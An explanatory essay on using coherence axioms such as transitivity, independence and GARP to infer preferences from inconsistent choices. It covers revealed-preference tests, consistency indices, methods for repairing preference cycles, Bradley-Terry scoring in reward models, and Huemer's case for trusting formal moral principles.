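# Using coherence axioms to infer what people want from what they choose

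## What are coherence axioms, and why use them to infer what people want?

Coherence axioms are rules about how a person's preferences fit together. Under the best-known axiom, transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The axioms come from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use them to infer what people want from what they choose, which is easy enough when the choices agree with one another, but they often conflict.

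Suppose Nora is planning a holiday. She picks Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff. Her choices form a cycle, so a friend who wants to book her favourite as a surprise can't tell which city it is, because Nora has turned down each one for another. Perhaps one of the three choices was a mistake. If the mistake was picking Amsterdam over Cardiff, her favourite is Cardiff. If it was picking Bangkok over Amsterdam, her favourite is Amsterdam, and if it was picking Cardiff over Bangkok, her favourite is Bangkok. Transitivity gives the friend a reason to discard one of the choices, but no way to tell which one.

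There may also have been no slip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) retells a case of George Schumm's about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its nicer red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its nicer green one, and box 3 to box 1 for its nicer blue one, and in each comparison the other two colours come out equal. Every choice has a sensible reason behind it, and the choices still go round in a circle. (The buyer is already a little intransitive about single balls. The red ball in box 1 beats the one in box 2, yet neither seems any better or worse than the one in box 3.)

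### The axioms

A preference, in the usual philosophical sense, is a person's comparative evaluation of two options. Nora prefers Cardiff to Bangkok if she considers Cardiff better. Her preference relation is the set of all her rankings of pairs of options. Theorists usually define it using one relation, "at least as good as". Nora is indifferent between Cardiff and Bangkok if she considers each at least as good as the other, and she prefers Cardiff if she considers Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok but not Bangkok at least as good as Cardiff.

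Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who can rank any two dishes on the menu, ties allowed, has complete preferences over the menu. If preferences are just patterns of choice, completeness is almost automatic, because a person who has to choose will choose something. It is much more demanding if preferences are judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. This person has no ranking of the two, which is different from ranking them equal. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. According to the same entry, most decision theorists accept a weaker requirement from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that it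 should be possible to fill the gaps in a person's preferences without breaking any of the other axioms.

Under transitivity, a person who prefers soup to salad and salad to a sandwich also prefers soup to a sandwich.

Independence concerns gambles, which decision theorists call lotteries. If someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, they should still prefer A when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. For example, someone who prefers a bicycle to a scooter should prefer a raffle ticket with a one-in-ten chance of a bicycle to a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of a scooter, if the losing tickets in both raffles get the same box of chocolates. Both raffles offer the same chance of the chocolates, so the chocolates shouldn't affect the choice.

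The independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, has a confusingly similar name but concerns how choices change with the menu of options. If someone chooses an option from a larger set, she should still choose it when options she didn't choose are removed. A customer who picks vanilla from vanilla, chocolate and strawberry should not switch to chocolate when the strawberry runs out. Polite people can violate this rule. In the encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest named Erna takes an apple when the bowl also holds an orange, but takes nothing when the apple is the last piece of fruit.

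### Utility

Suppose Nora changes her mind and ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. A utility function assigns a number to each city so that the city she prefers gets the higher number. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 work, and so do 900, 2 and 1, because at this stage only their order matters. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive.

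To learn how far apart the cities are, an observer needs lotteries. Frank Ramsey had the idea in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed it in the 1940s. Ask Nora to imagine a ticket that sends her to Cardiff with some probability and to Amsterdam otherwise. What probability would make the ticket exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok? If she answers three quarters, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at the bottom and Cardiff at the top. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok gets 0.75, which is also the ticket's expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

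EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here, Bangkok's utility is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. The end points, 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff, are arbitrary. If we set them to 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, and Nora's preferences stay the same.

This method assumes that she values a ticket at its expected utility. Informally, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and a further condition called continuity, then there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries that way satisfies all four conditions. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. This implies that a person would accept some tiny risk of death for ten dollars. People do accept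 such a risk when they cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, though the implication can sound monstrous.

The theorem applies to Nora even if she does no sums and doesn't care about pleasure, because utility here is only a summary of her preferences. An observer can use that summary to work out preferences she hasn't stated. Suppose she is offered a choice between an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam and a 60 per cent chance of Bangkok with Amsterdam otherwise. The first has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.45, so the observer can tell without asking her that she prefers the first. Her ranking of the three cities and one probability, together with the axioms, determine her preference between any two lotteries over those cities.

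### Formal axioms and substantive judgements

The axioms exclude certain combinations of preferences, but they don't rank any particular city above another. A traveller who ranks Amsterdam first can satisfy all of them, and so can one who would pay to avoid it. By contrast, "Bangkok is better than Amsterdam", "pain is bad" and "it is wrong to break a promise" are substantive judgements, because each evaluates a particular thing, outcome or kind of act.

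In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2008) draws the same distinction among moral intuitions, by which he means how things seem to someone considering a question before they reason about it. Some intuitions concern a single case, such as a child drowning in a shallow pond. Others concern moderately general rules, such as keeping promises, or very general principles, such as that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. Formal intuitions, as Huemer calls them, constrain how evaluations fit together without evaluating anything themselves. His first example is the transitivity of "better than", and he thinks formal intuitions are unusually trustworthy. An intuition can be abstract without being formal. The principle about best consequences is very abstract, but it still classifies some acts as right.

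The line is not perfectly sharp. Huemer's list also includes the principle that adding something valuable to a state of affairs makes it better, as long as nothing bad is added and nothing already there is removed or loses value. This principle is not about any particular good, but someone who thinks a handsome chair can spoil a room, even when every other object in it is as fine as before, will find it a substantive claim about how value adds up. Transitivity and independence look safer, but each rule has to be checked separately for substantive commitments.

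### Three uses of an axiom

An axiom can be a description of how people choose, a standard for how they ought to choose, or an assumption an observer makes when interpreting the data. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) separated the first two by comparing his axioms with logic. Logic describes human thought only crudely, because people make logical mistakes, but nobody concludes from those mistakes that logic is wrong. Savage thought his own axioms were a similarly "crude and shallow" theory of behaviour, useful in limited domains, and he wanted them mainly to police his own decisions.

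Savage admitted that he couldn't refute someone who broke the axioms and preferred their own taste to his theory. He could only report his own experience. When he caught himself in a cycle like Nora's, he felt the kind of discomfort people feel when their beliefs contradict each other, and he found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences.

An observer can also use an axiom as an assumption. Nora's friend assumes that she has a transitive ranking and interprets her choices accordingly, rather than testing whether she is transitive or telling her to be. The philosopher Donald Davidson defended something like this by analogy with length. People interpret "longer than" to be transitive because they could not make sense of measurements in which A was longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A. Davidson held that they must try to do the same with "preferred to". In practice, the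 assumption lets the observer fill gaps, as with the lotteries Nora never saw, and correct errors by overruling a choice she did make. Correcting errors is much bolder, because it sets the observer's axiom against the person's own testimony.

Evidence for one of these uses is not necessarily evidence for the others. The psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that the data from many experiments designed to catch people in cycles are compatible with transitive preferences, provided that those preferences vary from one occasion to the next. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library in 20 cases out of 30, the library over the coffee shop in 20 out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre in 20 out of 30. She always picks whichever is nearer to where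 she is teaching that day, so her ranking is transitive every day, but she has three different rankings. Transitivity may therefore describe her perfectly well even though there is no single ranking behind her choices for an observer to infer. Its accuracy as a description also wouldn't show that people who depart from it are making a mistake.

Even if transitivity is a sound standard and Nora ought to get rid of her cycle, she may not have had an orderly ranking all along that one of her choices failed to reflect. She may have to make up her mind, in which case resolving the cycle creates a preference that the friend could not have discovered beforehand. Savage's description of his own experience includes both possibilities. On reflection, he wrote, at least one of the three preferences is "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". He first describes finding that he never had the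 preference, and then describes dropping it.

The axioms' usefulness to the observer is even weaker support for them. Some axioms are included because a theorem can't be proved without them. Jeffrey wrote of a condition in his own decision theory, "The axiom is there because we need it." An observer determined to make the axioms fit can nearly always do so by redescribing the options, for instance by counting the last apple in the bowl as a different option from an apple with an orange beside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory notes that a theory that every possible pattern of choice satisfies no longer sets a standard that anyone could fail.

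### From Samuelson to machine learning

These uses became entangled partly because of the theory's history. Economists once explained choice by the pursuit of pleasure. Around 1900, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure, and that economics should use only the order in which people rank things. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" by defining preference through choice. In this sense, Nora has a "revealed preference" for X over Y if she took X when she could have had Y. Consistency then becomes a rule about choices. If she picks X when Y is available, she should never pick Y but not X when both are available. Most economists never followed Samuelson in defining preference without reference to the mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, but they kept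 using choices to derive rankings and test the axioms.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added their proof of the utility theorem to the second edition in 1947. Savage's book extended the result to situations where the probabilities are not given. Under his axioms, a person's preferences among uncertain prospects determine both a utility function and a single set of probabilities that represents her beliefs. For example, if a man holding two unbroken eggs is offered a dollar for correctly naming a good one, his guess reveals which egg he thinks is more likely to be good. Zappia, in *Rationality under uncertainty*, argues that Savage continued Samuelson's insistence on observable choice over introspection, though Samuelson at first severely criticized expected utility. Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility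 Theory*, recounts how the theory went on to dominate the economics of risky choice until the 1990s.

The French economist Maurice Allais famously challenged it in 1953 with a pair of choices in which many people violate independence without seeming unreasonable. *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014) argues that the debate that followed went badly because Allais and Savage had incompatible ideas of what an axiom is. Allais treated each axiom as an empirical claim that observation could refute directly, while Savage did not.

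More recently, computer scientists have tried to get machines to learn what people want from their behavior. In an essay about repairing inconsistent preferences on the online forum LessWrong, niplav highlights two results. In 2016, Owain Evans and colleagues built a program that could infer the preferences of simulated agents who held false beliefs and gave too much weight to the near future. Its inferences resembled those that people made about the same agents. Two years later, Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong argued that no such method can succeed in general, because a preference for an action and a systematic bias towards it explain the action equally well.

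Nora's friend, like the machine, has three choices to go on and a rule that they can't all be right. The friend should overrule a choice only if the rule is more reliable than the judgement behind that choice. Even then, the rule may not settle much, because three different cities remain possible.

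## How do the axioms turn choices into conclusions about preferences?

When a person's choices are consistent with one another, transitivity lets an observer infer preferences between options that were never offered together. Suppose Nora has a ranking of ten cities, and her friend happens to ask only about neighbours in that ranking, such as Cardiff or Bangkok, then Bangkok or Amsterdam. Nora's nine answers form a chain from the top of the ranking to the bottom, so they settle all 45 pairs. Usually the friend won't know which cities are neighbours and will need more questions. Twenty-one either-or answers can distinguish at most 2²¹ rankings, or about 2.1 million, and ten cities have about 3.6 million possible rankings. The friend may therefore need 22 questions, which is still fewer than half of the pairs, but she will never need more than that if she chooses them well.

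### Reading preferences from purchases

People often pick from more than two options, as when a shopper picks one basket of goods from all those he can afford. If he buys basket X when basket Y cost no more, he reveals that he considers X at least as good as Y. If Y was cheaper, he reveals a strict preference for X, because he could have bought Y and something extra.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, excludes cycles among these preferences. Suppose a shopper's purchases reveal, either directly or through a chain of other baskets, that he likes basket X at least as much as basket Y. Under GARP, he never buys Y when X is cheaper.

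Suppose Tom buys only apples and pears. In January, apples cost £1 and pears £2, and he spends £10 on two apples and four pears. In February the prices are swapped, and he spends £10 on four apples and two pears. He could have bought February's basket for £8 in January, and January's basket for £8 in February. He has therefore revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other, which violates GARP.

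Suppose instead that Tom bought six apples and two pears in January, and two apples and six pears in February, spending £10 each time. February's basket would have cost £14 at January's prices, and January's basket would have cost £14 at February's prices. He never chose one basket when £10 would also have bought the other, so his purchases satisfy GARP.

Anyone who always buys the best affordable basket, and for whom more is better, satisfies GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a short proof: if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, increasing utility function under which every basket was the best the shopper could afford. For the consistent version of Tom, one such function is

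U = min(a + 2p, 2a + p)

where a is the number of apples, p is the number of pears, and "min" means the smaller of the two sums. The sum a + 2p is simply the cost of a basket at January's prices. No basket that Tom could afford in January scores above 10, and the one he bought scores exactly 10. The sum 2a + p does the same job for February. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, describe a similar theorem of Marcel Richter's for choices from menus of any kind, where the condition is again an absence of cycles.

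Other functions also fit Tom's purchases. Adding 1 to the first sum gives January's basket a score of 11 and leaves February's at 10, and both purchases are still the best he could afford. Adding 1 to the second sum instead puts February's basket ahead. The two purchases don't show which basket he prefers, because he never had the chance to choose between them. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) gives the general rule that a consistent preference can put Y strictly above X unless some chain of purchases reveals that X is at least as good as Y.

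Even so, an observer can partly predict what Tom will do next. Suppose that in March apples and pears both cost £1 and he has £8 to spend, so he can afford anything from eight apples to eight pears. Seven apples and one pear would have cost £9 in January, when he spent £10 on six apples and two pears, so he has already revealed a strict preference for January's basket. That basket costs exactly £8 in March, so if he buys seven apples and one pear instead, he completes a cycle. The same reasoning excludes every basket with more than six apples, and February's purchase excludes every basket with fewer than two. If Tom spends all his money and still satisfies GARP, he will buy between two and six apples.

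Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, developed a way to test purchases for consistency, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. This method gives a range rather than the single figure a formula would give. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, explain that data on more purchases can only narrow the range or leave it unchanged, but that with little data the range may be too wide to be much use.

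GARP also depends on a mild assumption about what people value. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that any purchases are compatible with a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets. To get a test that someone could fail, economists assume that a shopper always prefers some slightly different basket, typically one with a little more in it. The same problem arises with Nora's cycle of cities. If she likes all three equally, she can pick either city from any pair without inconsistency, and the friend can rule this out only by assuming that her picks express strict preferences.

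Passing the test may not mean much either. Crawford and De Rock describe a check, due to Stephen Bronars, that compares real shoppers with imaginary ones who choose at random from the same budgets. A shopper who picked a random point along Tom's budget line each month would break GARP only by buying fewer than 3⅓ apples in January, when they were cheap, and more than 3⅓ in February, when they were expensive. Each has a one in three chance of happening, so the random shopper passes eight times out of nine. Tom's pass is therefore only weak evidence that he has a consistent ranking.

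### How much transitivity excludes

The test is much harder to pass by luck when there are more options. With three options there are three pairs and eight possible patterns of answers. Six of the patterns are rankings and two are cycles, so a person who tosses a coin for each answer looks transitive three times out of four. With ten options there are 45 pairs and 2⁴⁵ patterns, or about 35 trillion. Only 10! = 3,628,800 are strict rankings, about one in ten million. If Nora's 45 answers formed a ranking, the friend could be confident that she hadn't been tossing coins.

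But suppose the friend knew only that Nora's preferences were transitive and had not heard any of her answers. All 3,628,800 rankings of the ten cities would still be possible, and each city comes first in a tenth of them, so the friend could do no better than guess her favourite at random. Her answers rule out some of the rankings, and transitivity extends those answers to other pairs.

### How inconsistent is inconsistent?

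Most people contradict themselves if they make enough choices. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets whose prices changed from round to round. Only 20 satisfied GARP perfectly. A pass-or-fail test would put nearly everyone in the same group, so economists also measure how badly each person violates it.

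Afriat proposed shrinking every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. In the version where Tom breaks GARP, he turned down an £8 basket each time he spent £10. If we suppose he had only £8 to spend each month, neither purchase reveals a strict preference, and the cycle disappears. His efficiency index is therefore 0.8, which economists interpret as wasting up to a fifth of his money. By this measure, most of Dembo and colleagues' subjects were close to consistent, since at least 68 per cent scored above 0.9.

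The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another. Tom scores one half, because the observer must drop one of his two purchases. He would still score one half if each rejected basket had been only a penny cheaper, although Afriat's index would then be almost 1.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the ranking closest to what the person chose. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) describes the calculation. For each possible ranking, the observer counts how many of the available options rank above the chosen one in each choice. The swaps index is the lowest total for any ranking, with each choice weighted by how often it occurs. If a diner picks the dish that a ranking places second of six, that counts as one swap, and if she picks the last, it counts as five. The Houtman-Maks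 index would treat either choice as a single observation to drop. When all the choices are between two options, the two indices are equal, because the only possible swap is a reversal.

The swaps index is hard to compute because, as *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes, its definition involves a search over every possible ranking of the options. Twenty options have more than two quintillion rankings.

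A person's consistency score in one setting may not show how far to trust their choices in another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain with 22 investment decisions each customer made in an experiment. The supermarket and investment scores were uncorrelated on all four indices tested, including Afriat's and Houtman and Maks's. Scores on different experimental tasks did correlate moderately, so they are not just noise. But someone who invests consistently may still buy groceries inconsistently, so an observer has to measure consistency separately in each setting. Consistency in the supermarket also varied with the season, the time of day and discounts, and some of the apparent inconsistency there may come from people wanting different food at different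 times.

### Repairing Nora's cycle

An index measures how inconsistent Nora's preferences are, but her friend still has to decide which holiday to book. Suppose Nora also rates the strength of each preference in points. She prefers Cardiff to Bangkok by 3 points, Bangkok to Amsterdam by 2, and Amsterdam to Cardiff by 1.

The friend might try to overrule Nora as little as possible. niplav draws inconsistent preferences as arrows between options and looks for the consistent rankings that require the fewest changes to the arrows. This doesn't help with Nora's cycle, because reversing any one of its three arrows produces a consistent ranking. Such ties are common. In the draft *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav had a computer repair randomly generated preferences, many of which had missing comparisons as well as cycles. With three options, there were on average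 about four equally good repairs, and fewer than one case in ten had a single best one. With six options, the average was about forty.

Nora's points break the tie. For each ranking of the cities, the friend adds up the points behind every preference that the ranking contradicts. The ranking Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam contradicts only her preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff, so its total is 1. Every other ranking has a total of at least 2. The friend therefore reverses that preference, her weakest, and books Cardiff. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) uses a weighted rule of this kind, within a test of random choice, to find the ordering nearest to a set of numbers.

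Hodge decomposition, which niplav also considers, adjusts all three preferences at once. If each city had a score and Nora's points were the differences between scores, the differences around the loop from Cardiff to Bangkok to Amsterdam and back to Cardiff would add up to zero, because the loop ends at the score where it began. Nora's add up to 6. The method treats this as a circular component of 2 on each of the three links and removes it, which leaves 1, 0 and −1. Cardiff is now one point above both Bangkok and Amsterdam, which are tied.

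With more options, the loops overlap and simple averaging no longer works. The observer instead chooses scores s that minimize

Σ (yᵢⱼ − (sᵢ − sⱼ))²

where yᵢⱼ is the number of points by which the person prefers option i to option j. This gives the same answer for Nora. Scores of 1, 0 and 0 miss each of her three figures by 2, for a total squared error of 12, and no other scores do better unless they have the same differences.

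*The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) proposes a more cautious method. An observer accepts a preference for X over Y only if no third option conflicts with it. A third option Z conflicts if the person ranks Y at least as high as Z and Z at least as high as X, and at least one of those two preferences is strict. Nora prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, but Amsterdam conflicts with this preference because she also prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Her other two preferences fail in the same way. The transitive core therefore ranks none of the three cities, and the friend has to ask her again or pick at random.

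Nishimura has a reason for leaving the three cities unranked. The core ignores points and uses only the direction of each preference, and by that measure the cities are in the same position, since each beats one and loses to another. If a method ranked Cardiff above Bangkok on this evidence, and the cities' names made no difference, it would also have to rank Bangkok above Amsterdam and Amsterdam above Cardiff, which recreates the cycle. The friend could declare a three-way tie, but then she would be inferring that Bangkok is at least as good as Cardiff when Nora has only ever shown the opposite. Nishimura therefore formally requires that names don't matter and that an observer infers no preference that the choices fail to show. The transitive core is the only method that meets these two conditions and four others.

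One of those four conditions is that the observer accepts any preference that isn't part of a cycle. That is reasonable if mistakes show up as contradictions. But if a smoker consistently chooses cigarettes and consistently wishes he hadn't, the observer would conclude that he wants to smoke. Nishimura acknowledges that economists studying habits and temptation don't always assume this condition.

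Because the transitive core is cautious, even a small inconsistency can leave many comparisons unresolved. Suppose a woman ranks ten wines consistently, except that she picks the worst over the best when choosing between those two. Reversing that one choice restores the whole ranking. The transitive core ranks the middle eight wines but leaves the best and the worst unranked against every other wine, so the observer loses 17 of the 45 comparisons. If the odd choice was a mistake, this discards a lot of good evidence.

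In other cases, though, the core can recover preferences that a person's direct choices don't show. Suppose a man likes his tea as sweet as possible but can't taste a difference of one spoonful of sugar or less. Cups with 1 and 1.5 spoonfuls seem equally good to him, as do cups with 1.5 and 2.3, but he prefers 2.3 to 1. Because he prefers the cup with 2.3 to the cup with 1 but not to the cup with 1.5, an observer can infer that 1.5 is better for him than 1. Nishimura proves that the core recovers the man's complete underlying ranking here, provided that the cups range over more than twice the smallest difference he can notice.

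The method requires data comparing every pair of options. If some comparisons are missing, no method satisfies all six of Nishimura's conditions, and he leaves open what an observer should do instead. With hundreds of options, a person would have to answer tens of thousands of questions before anyone could apply the method.

### Scores from repeated choices

Nora gave her points directly, but people often can't say how strongly they feel. An observer who sees the same choice many times can use how often each option wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each option i has a score Vᵢ, and the probability that the person picks i over j is

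P(i over j) = e^Vᵢ / (e^Vᵢ + e^Vⱼ)

The observer looks for the scores that make the actual choices most probable. Suppose Nora picks Cardiff over Bangkok three times out of four, and Bangkok over Amsterdam three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 for each pair, so the model gives odds of 9 to 1 for Cardiff over Amsterdam, a pair she may never have seen. Transitivity alone would imply that Cardiff ranks above Amsterdam, but not by how much.

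In the model, the scores stay fixed and any other variation in answers is random error. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, list mood, limited attention and misreading the question as possible sources of this error. They cite evidence that people who face the same risky choice again repeat their answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. An observer who took every answer at face value would therefore find many contradictions, and the model gives a principled way to average them out.

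The model can also average out real preferences. The adviser in Regenwetter and colleagues' example ranks three meeting places differently depending on where she is teaching. Over many meetings, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. Each place wins half its comparisons overall, so the best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts an even chance for every pair. An observer would conclude that she doesn't care where she meets her student, though she has a firm preference every day.

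Developers of language models use the same formula to learn what people want from an AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that gives each answer a single score. Chen and Liu note that Bradley-Terry is one of the models developers use to fit these scores. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. A single score can't represent a cycle. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The fitted scores are equal, as they are for the adviser. Chen and Liu explain that when the comparisons come from many people, the error term stands for the differences between them. A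 reward model of this kind therefore represents their disagreement in the same way as it represents one person's lapses of attention.

### Choosing between repairs

In Nora's original cycle, reversing the weakest preference and Hodge decomposition both put Cardiff first. Both methods produce transitive rankings, but they can produce different winners. Suppose she had preferred Cardiff to Bangkok by 6 points, Bangkok to Amsterdam by 1, and Amsterdam to Cardiff by 2. Reversing the weakest preference, Bangkok over Amsterdam, gives the ranking Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok, so the friend books Amsterdam. Hodge decomposition subtracts 3 points from each link and gives Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok, so the friend books Cardiff.

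The two methods disagree because they treat indirect evidence differently. When Nora compared Amsterdam and Cardiff directly, she favoured Amsterdam by 2. Her answers about Bangkok imply that she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam by 6 + 1 = 7. Hodge decomposition takes a weighted average of the two routes, with twice as much weight on the direct one because it involves one judgement instead of two. The result is (2 × −2 + 7) / 3 = 1 point in Cardiff's favour. The friend instead reverses the weakest preference and takes the direction of the others as correct, including Nora's direct preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff.

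Which is better depends on how Nora makes mistakes. If each of her figures is the true difference plus a random error, and the errors are independent and about equally large, averaging makes sense. If she sometimes names the wrong city, and does so less often when she feels strongly, discarding the weakest answer makes more sense. Averaging also requires that a point mean the same thing in every comparison. If Nora gave Cardiff 6 points over Bangkok because she had just read about a heatwave in Thailand, that figure should count for less.

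The formal results about these methods all depend on conditions of this sort. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the ranking with the fewest swaps is the person's true ranking under a large class of models of imperfect choice. Lu and Netzer extended the index to shopping budgets and found that the result still holds under a condition that some models of interest satisfy and others violate. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) proves a similar result for people who sometimes choose on impulse and sometimes after deliberation, provided that the two ways of thinking are consistent with each other in a sense the paper defines. Each theorem assumes something about how choices go wrong that an observer who sees only the choices may not be able to check.

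Transitivity doesn't determine which method the friend should choose, because it restricts only her final ranking, and every repaired ranking is transitive. To choose a method, she has to know or assume something about Nora. If she knew that Nora had answered the question about Amsterdam and Cardiff while running for a bus, she would have good reason to discard that answer, however many points Nora had put on it.

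## Why might formal principles deserve more trust than judgements about particular values?

Every way of removing the cycle from Nora's preferences keeps transitivity by rejecting at least one of the answers she gave her friend. The friend could instead accept all three answers and give up the assumption that preferences can't run in a circle.

Philosophers face the same choice when a moral principle conflicts with a judgement about a particular case. They usually adjust both until they are consistent, giving up as few strong convictions as possible. This method, called reflective equilibrium, weighs convictions by their strength. Huemer thinks that is a mistake, because some of people's strongest convictions are prejudices. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, he argues that philosophers should also consider where a conviction is likely to have come from, and that formal principles such as transitivity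 are unusually trustworthy by that standard. He assumes that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks about them, so an intuition can be mistaken, just as eyesight can.

### Four reasons to doubt moral intuitions

Huemer begins with the case for trusting no moral intuitions at all. One reason is that they conflict. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to keep one's clothes clean. Most also think it is not seriously wrong to keep money that could save a starving child overseas. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that the cases differ only in how near or conspicuous the child is, which most people agree is irrelevant, and conclude that keeping the money is seriously wrong. But on their view, failing to give away nearly everything one owns is comparable to murder, which a sceptic can say is no easier to believe than the alternatives.

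Another reason is that intuitions vary with culture. Huemer cites a survey that lists 1,045 societies with at least occasional polygamy and 186 that were exclusively monogamous. Someone who finds polygamy obviously wrong would probably think otherwise if they had grown up in one of the 1,045.

Evolution raises a similar doubt. Parents who feel special duties to their own children leave more descendants, whether or not such duties exist. Eyesight also evolved, but nobody distrusts it for that reason, because it is only useful if it is accurate. Seeing a tiger helps an animal survive because there is usually a tiger there.

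Finally, people's interests and emotions can bias their judgements about particular values. A court would not let a defendant's mother sit on the jury, even though she might judge the case fairly. Someone who eats meat has a similar stake in whether animals' interests matter.

Philosophers call these debunking arguments because they cast doubt on a belief by explaining why people hold it. The philosopher Sharon Street adds that careful reflection can't solve the problem, because people can only test moral judgements against other moral judgements. If all of those judgements are distorted, the ones used to correct the others are distorted too.

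### Agreement and bias

Huemer answers Street with the analogy of a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two say the getaway car's number plate was X78 41A, and the other four each give a different number. The detective can be confident about X78 41A even though most of the witnesses are wrong, because the chance of two witnesses guessing the same wrong number is about one in 145 million. Likewise, if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate and the rest erred in various directions, the accurate ones would stand out because they fitted together.

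The analogy holds only if the witnesses formed their accounts independently. Moral intuitions may share a source, and then they can agree without being right, like witnesses who have all read the same misprint in a newspaper. For example, evolution could have given people both a strong preference for their relatives and a strong loyalty to their group. Those attitudes fit together well, but their shared origin could explain that whether or not they are right.

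Huemer's second reply, that each bias pushes in a particular direction, partly deals with this. Evolution favours attitudes that help people reproduce, culture favours local customs, and self-interest favours oneself. An intuition that favours none of these is unlikely to come from these biases. Huemer therefore recommends distrusting intuitions that promote reproduction, favour one's own society or benefit oneself, and building on a large body of other intuitions.

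This reply also has a weak point, because it assumes that evolution's influence leads away from the moral truth. If parents do have special duties to their children, evolution led people to the right answer. Huemer would call that a coincidence, and nobody should count on one. But we can't know whether it happened without knowing something about what parents owe their children, which is the question in dispute.

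### Why formal principles look safer

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to put more weight on judgements about cases or on general principles. Huemer thinks each has its own typical fault. Concrete intuitions, such as the one about the drowning child, are the most prone to bias, because people have strong feelings about particular situations and because evolution and culture mostly shape attitudes to specific kinds of behaviour. By contrast, few people have feelings about how to add up value, and it is hard to tell what any society's customs imply about it.

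Intuitions about abstract claims are more prone to overgeneralisation than intuitions about particular cases. People judge a general claim by the examples that come to mind, and overlook unusual ones. For example, it seems obvious that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. But if two assassins fire at the same man and the first bullet to arrive kills him, that shot caused his death even though the other bullet would have killed him anyway. The general claim is therefore false.

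Culture and emotion can distort mid-level principles, such as "adultery is wrong", because these principles are fairly specific. They are also general enough to have exceptions that people overlook.

Huemer's examples also suggest a drawback of abstract principles. He compares "killing deformed human infants is acceptable", which provokes strong feelings, with a principle that doesn't, that a being has a right to something only if it can desire it. Michael Tooley used that principle to defend infanticide. Readers may stay calm about it only because they haven't noticed what it permits, in which case their calm is a sign of overgeneralisation rather than good judgement.

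Formal intuitions, according to Huemer, avoid both faults. He gives six examples, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. A is better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C.
2. Two things that are alike in every non-evaluative respect are morally alike.
3. If A is permissible, and B is permissible given that one does A, then doing both is permissible.
4. If doing A is wrong and doing B is wrong, then doing both is wrong.
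5. Adding something valuable to a state of affairs makes it better, provided that nothing bad comes with it and nothing already there disappears or loses value.
6. Choosing A and B over A and C has the same moral status as choosing B over C when one knows that A exists anyway.

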